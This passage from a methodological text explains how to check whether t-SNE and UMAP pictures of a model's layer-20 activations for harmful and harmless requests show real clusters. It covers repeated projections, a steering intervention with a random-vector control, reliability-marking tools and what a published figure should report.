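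A silhouette score can also be low because the harmful requests form several compact clusters far from each other, for instance one about fraud and another about weapons. The average distance within the harmful group would then be large, even if no harmless request lay near any of these clusters. Computing the score for each topic separately would reveal this.

### Repeating the picture

The full-space tests do not depend on the layout, but the analyst should still check whether the published picture is typical. To avoid choosing a favourite, the analyst fixes a list of 31 pictures in advance: t-SNE at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100 and UMAP with 5, 15 and 50 neighbours, with five random seeds for each setting, plus one PCA view.

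If the islands appear at only one setting or with one seed, the published picture depended on a lucky choice. If they appear in all the t-SNE and UMAP pictures, the settings did not create them, but both methods could still be exaggerating the same small difference. If they are missing only from the PCA view, the distinction may lie along directions with little variance, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network. None of these outcomes would overturn the results from the full space.

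Repeating the projection on new data is a stronger test than rerunning it with new seeds. If the analyst collects another 2,000 requests from different sources and the islands disappear, they probably reflected how the researchers had assembled the original requests.

### Intervening on the model

So far, the example shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the analyst subtracts the average vector of the harmless training requests from that of the harmful ones. The analyst then adds this difference to the layer-20 vectors of held-out harmless requests and lets the model continue from there. As a control, the analyst repeats this with a random vector of the same length.

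Suppose the model refuses 3 per cent of the harmless requests normally, 81 per cent after the change and 4 per cent after the random change. The difference between the averages then affects whether the model refuses. Subtracting that difference from harmful requests should also make refusals rarer, and the analyst should test that separately.

Even then, the difference could represent harm or only that the model is about to refuse. One way to tell which is to ask the model whether a request is harmful, without asking it to carry the request out. If the change also alters those answers, it is more likely to involve harm itself.

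If the random vector had raised refusals just as much, the cause would probably have been general damage to the model. If neither vector had had any effect, the model might not use the information in layer 20, or other layers and tokens might carry copies of it. Because a failed intervention leaves both explanations open, it is weaker evidence than a successful one.

The intervention also does not support the claim about clusters. It moves vectors along a direction, and a direction can affect the model's behavior whether or not the vectors have a gap along it. After the check, the analyst can say that layer 20 distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, even on new topics, and that the difference influences refusals.

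### Tools that mark unreliable points

Some programs show where a projection is least reliable. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) is an interactive tool that lets users compare t-SNE layouts precomputed with different settings and then inspect one in detail. For any group of dots, it shows how well the layout preserves neighbours, using the same Jaccard distance as Chari and Pachter. It also shows the density around each point in the full space and how much that point contributes to t-SNE's final error.

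A dot can have a low remaining loss even when several of the dots around it do not belong there, because t-SNE penalises a missing neighbour much more than a false one. It is safer to check the neighbour measure as well.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues checked their tool against the Distill guide's warnings. The tool addresses the warnings about cluster sizes, distances between clusters, and shapes, and partly addresses the one about the choice of settings. It does not address the warning that random data can produce false clusters, so it would not have resolved the most basic doubt about the two islands, which is whether they were real clusters.

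A simpler approach is to colour each dot by its own reliability score. If the score is neighbour recall, a patch of low values means the neighbours shown there are unreliable. De Bodt and colleagues list several recent programs that colour dots by local quality, and Jeon and colleagues recommend marking badly placed points as the last step of any analysis.

Scores based on neighbours cannot detect every distortion. Each of Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets keeps every point's nearest neighbours from a clustered original, so a layout with two clusters would get the same recall for both datasets at every point. A plot of screen distances against full-space distances would reveal the difference, because the impostor's full-space distances would all fall within a narrow band. t-viSNE includes such a plot, called a Shepard heatmap.

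Jeon, Lee and colleagues, in *Unveiling High Dimensional Backstage*, reviewed 133 papers about unreliability in the analysis of projections, and *Navigating High Dimensional Backstage* puts tools that show where and how much a projection is distorted in a separate category. There is much less evidence that such tools help people draw better conclusions. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe their own user study's results as promising, and de Bodt and colleagues note that user studies of projections are rare. A convincing study would show two groups the same projections of data with known structure, mark the unreliable points for only one group, and count the false conclusions each group draws.

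### What a published figure should report

De Bodt and colleagues recommend that researchers name the software, its version and its settings, and report whether they tried other methods or settings. Researchers should also report whether a picture led to a later analysis. If a paper relies heavily on a picture, they should include a measure of the picture's quality, such as the share of variance explained for PCA or neighbour recall for t-SNE and UMAP, and put alternative pictures in a supplement.

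Some of their advice concerns how to draw the plot. Readers may take tick marks on a t-SNE or UMAP plot to mean that the distances are to scale, and labels such as "UMAP 1" to mean that the axes are meaningful, so both are better left out. PCA axes should be labelled with the share of variance for each component. One unit should have the same length on both axes, because stretching a plot changes its distances. Drawing the dots in random order prevents a large group from covering a small one just because it comes later in the file.

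Pictures of neural networks need a few more details: the model, the layer, the token, any scaling of the vectors, and how the researchers chose the items. The results from the full space should appear next to the picture, where a reader will see them. A caption for the invented example could read as follows:

> This UMAP view shows 2,000 requests, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless (layer 20, last token, 1,000 standardised dimensions). It uses umap-learn 0.5.0 with 15 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0.1, the default initialisation and seed 1. Neighbour recall (k = 10) is 22%. The silhouette score is 0.01 in the full space and 0.55 in this picture. Held-out accuracy on new topics and templates is 84%, compared with 64% for word counts and 61% for an untrained network. The gap between the islands is not to scale. The supplement contains the other 30 pictures.
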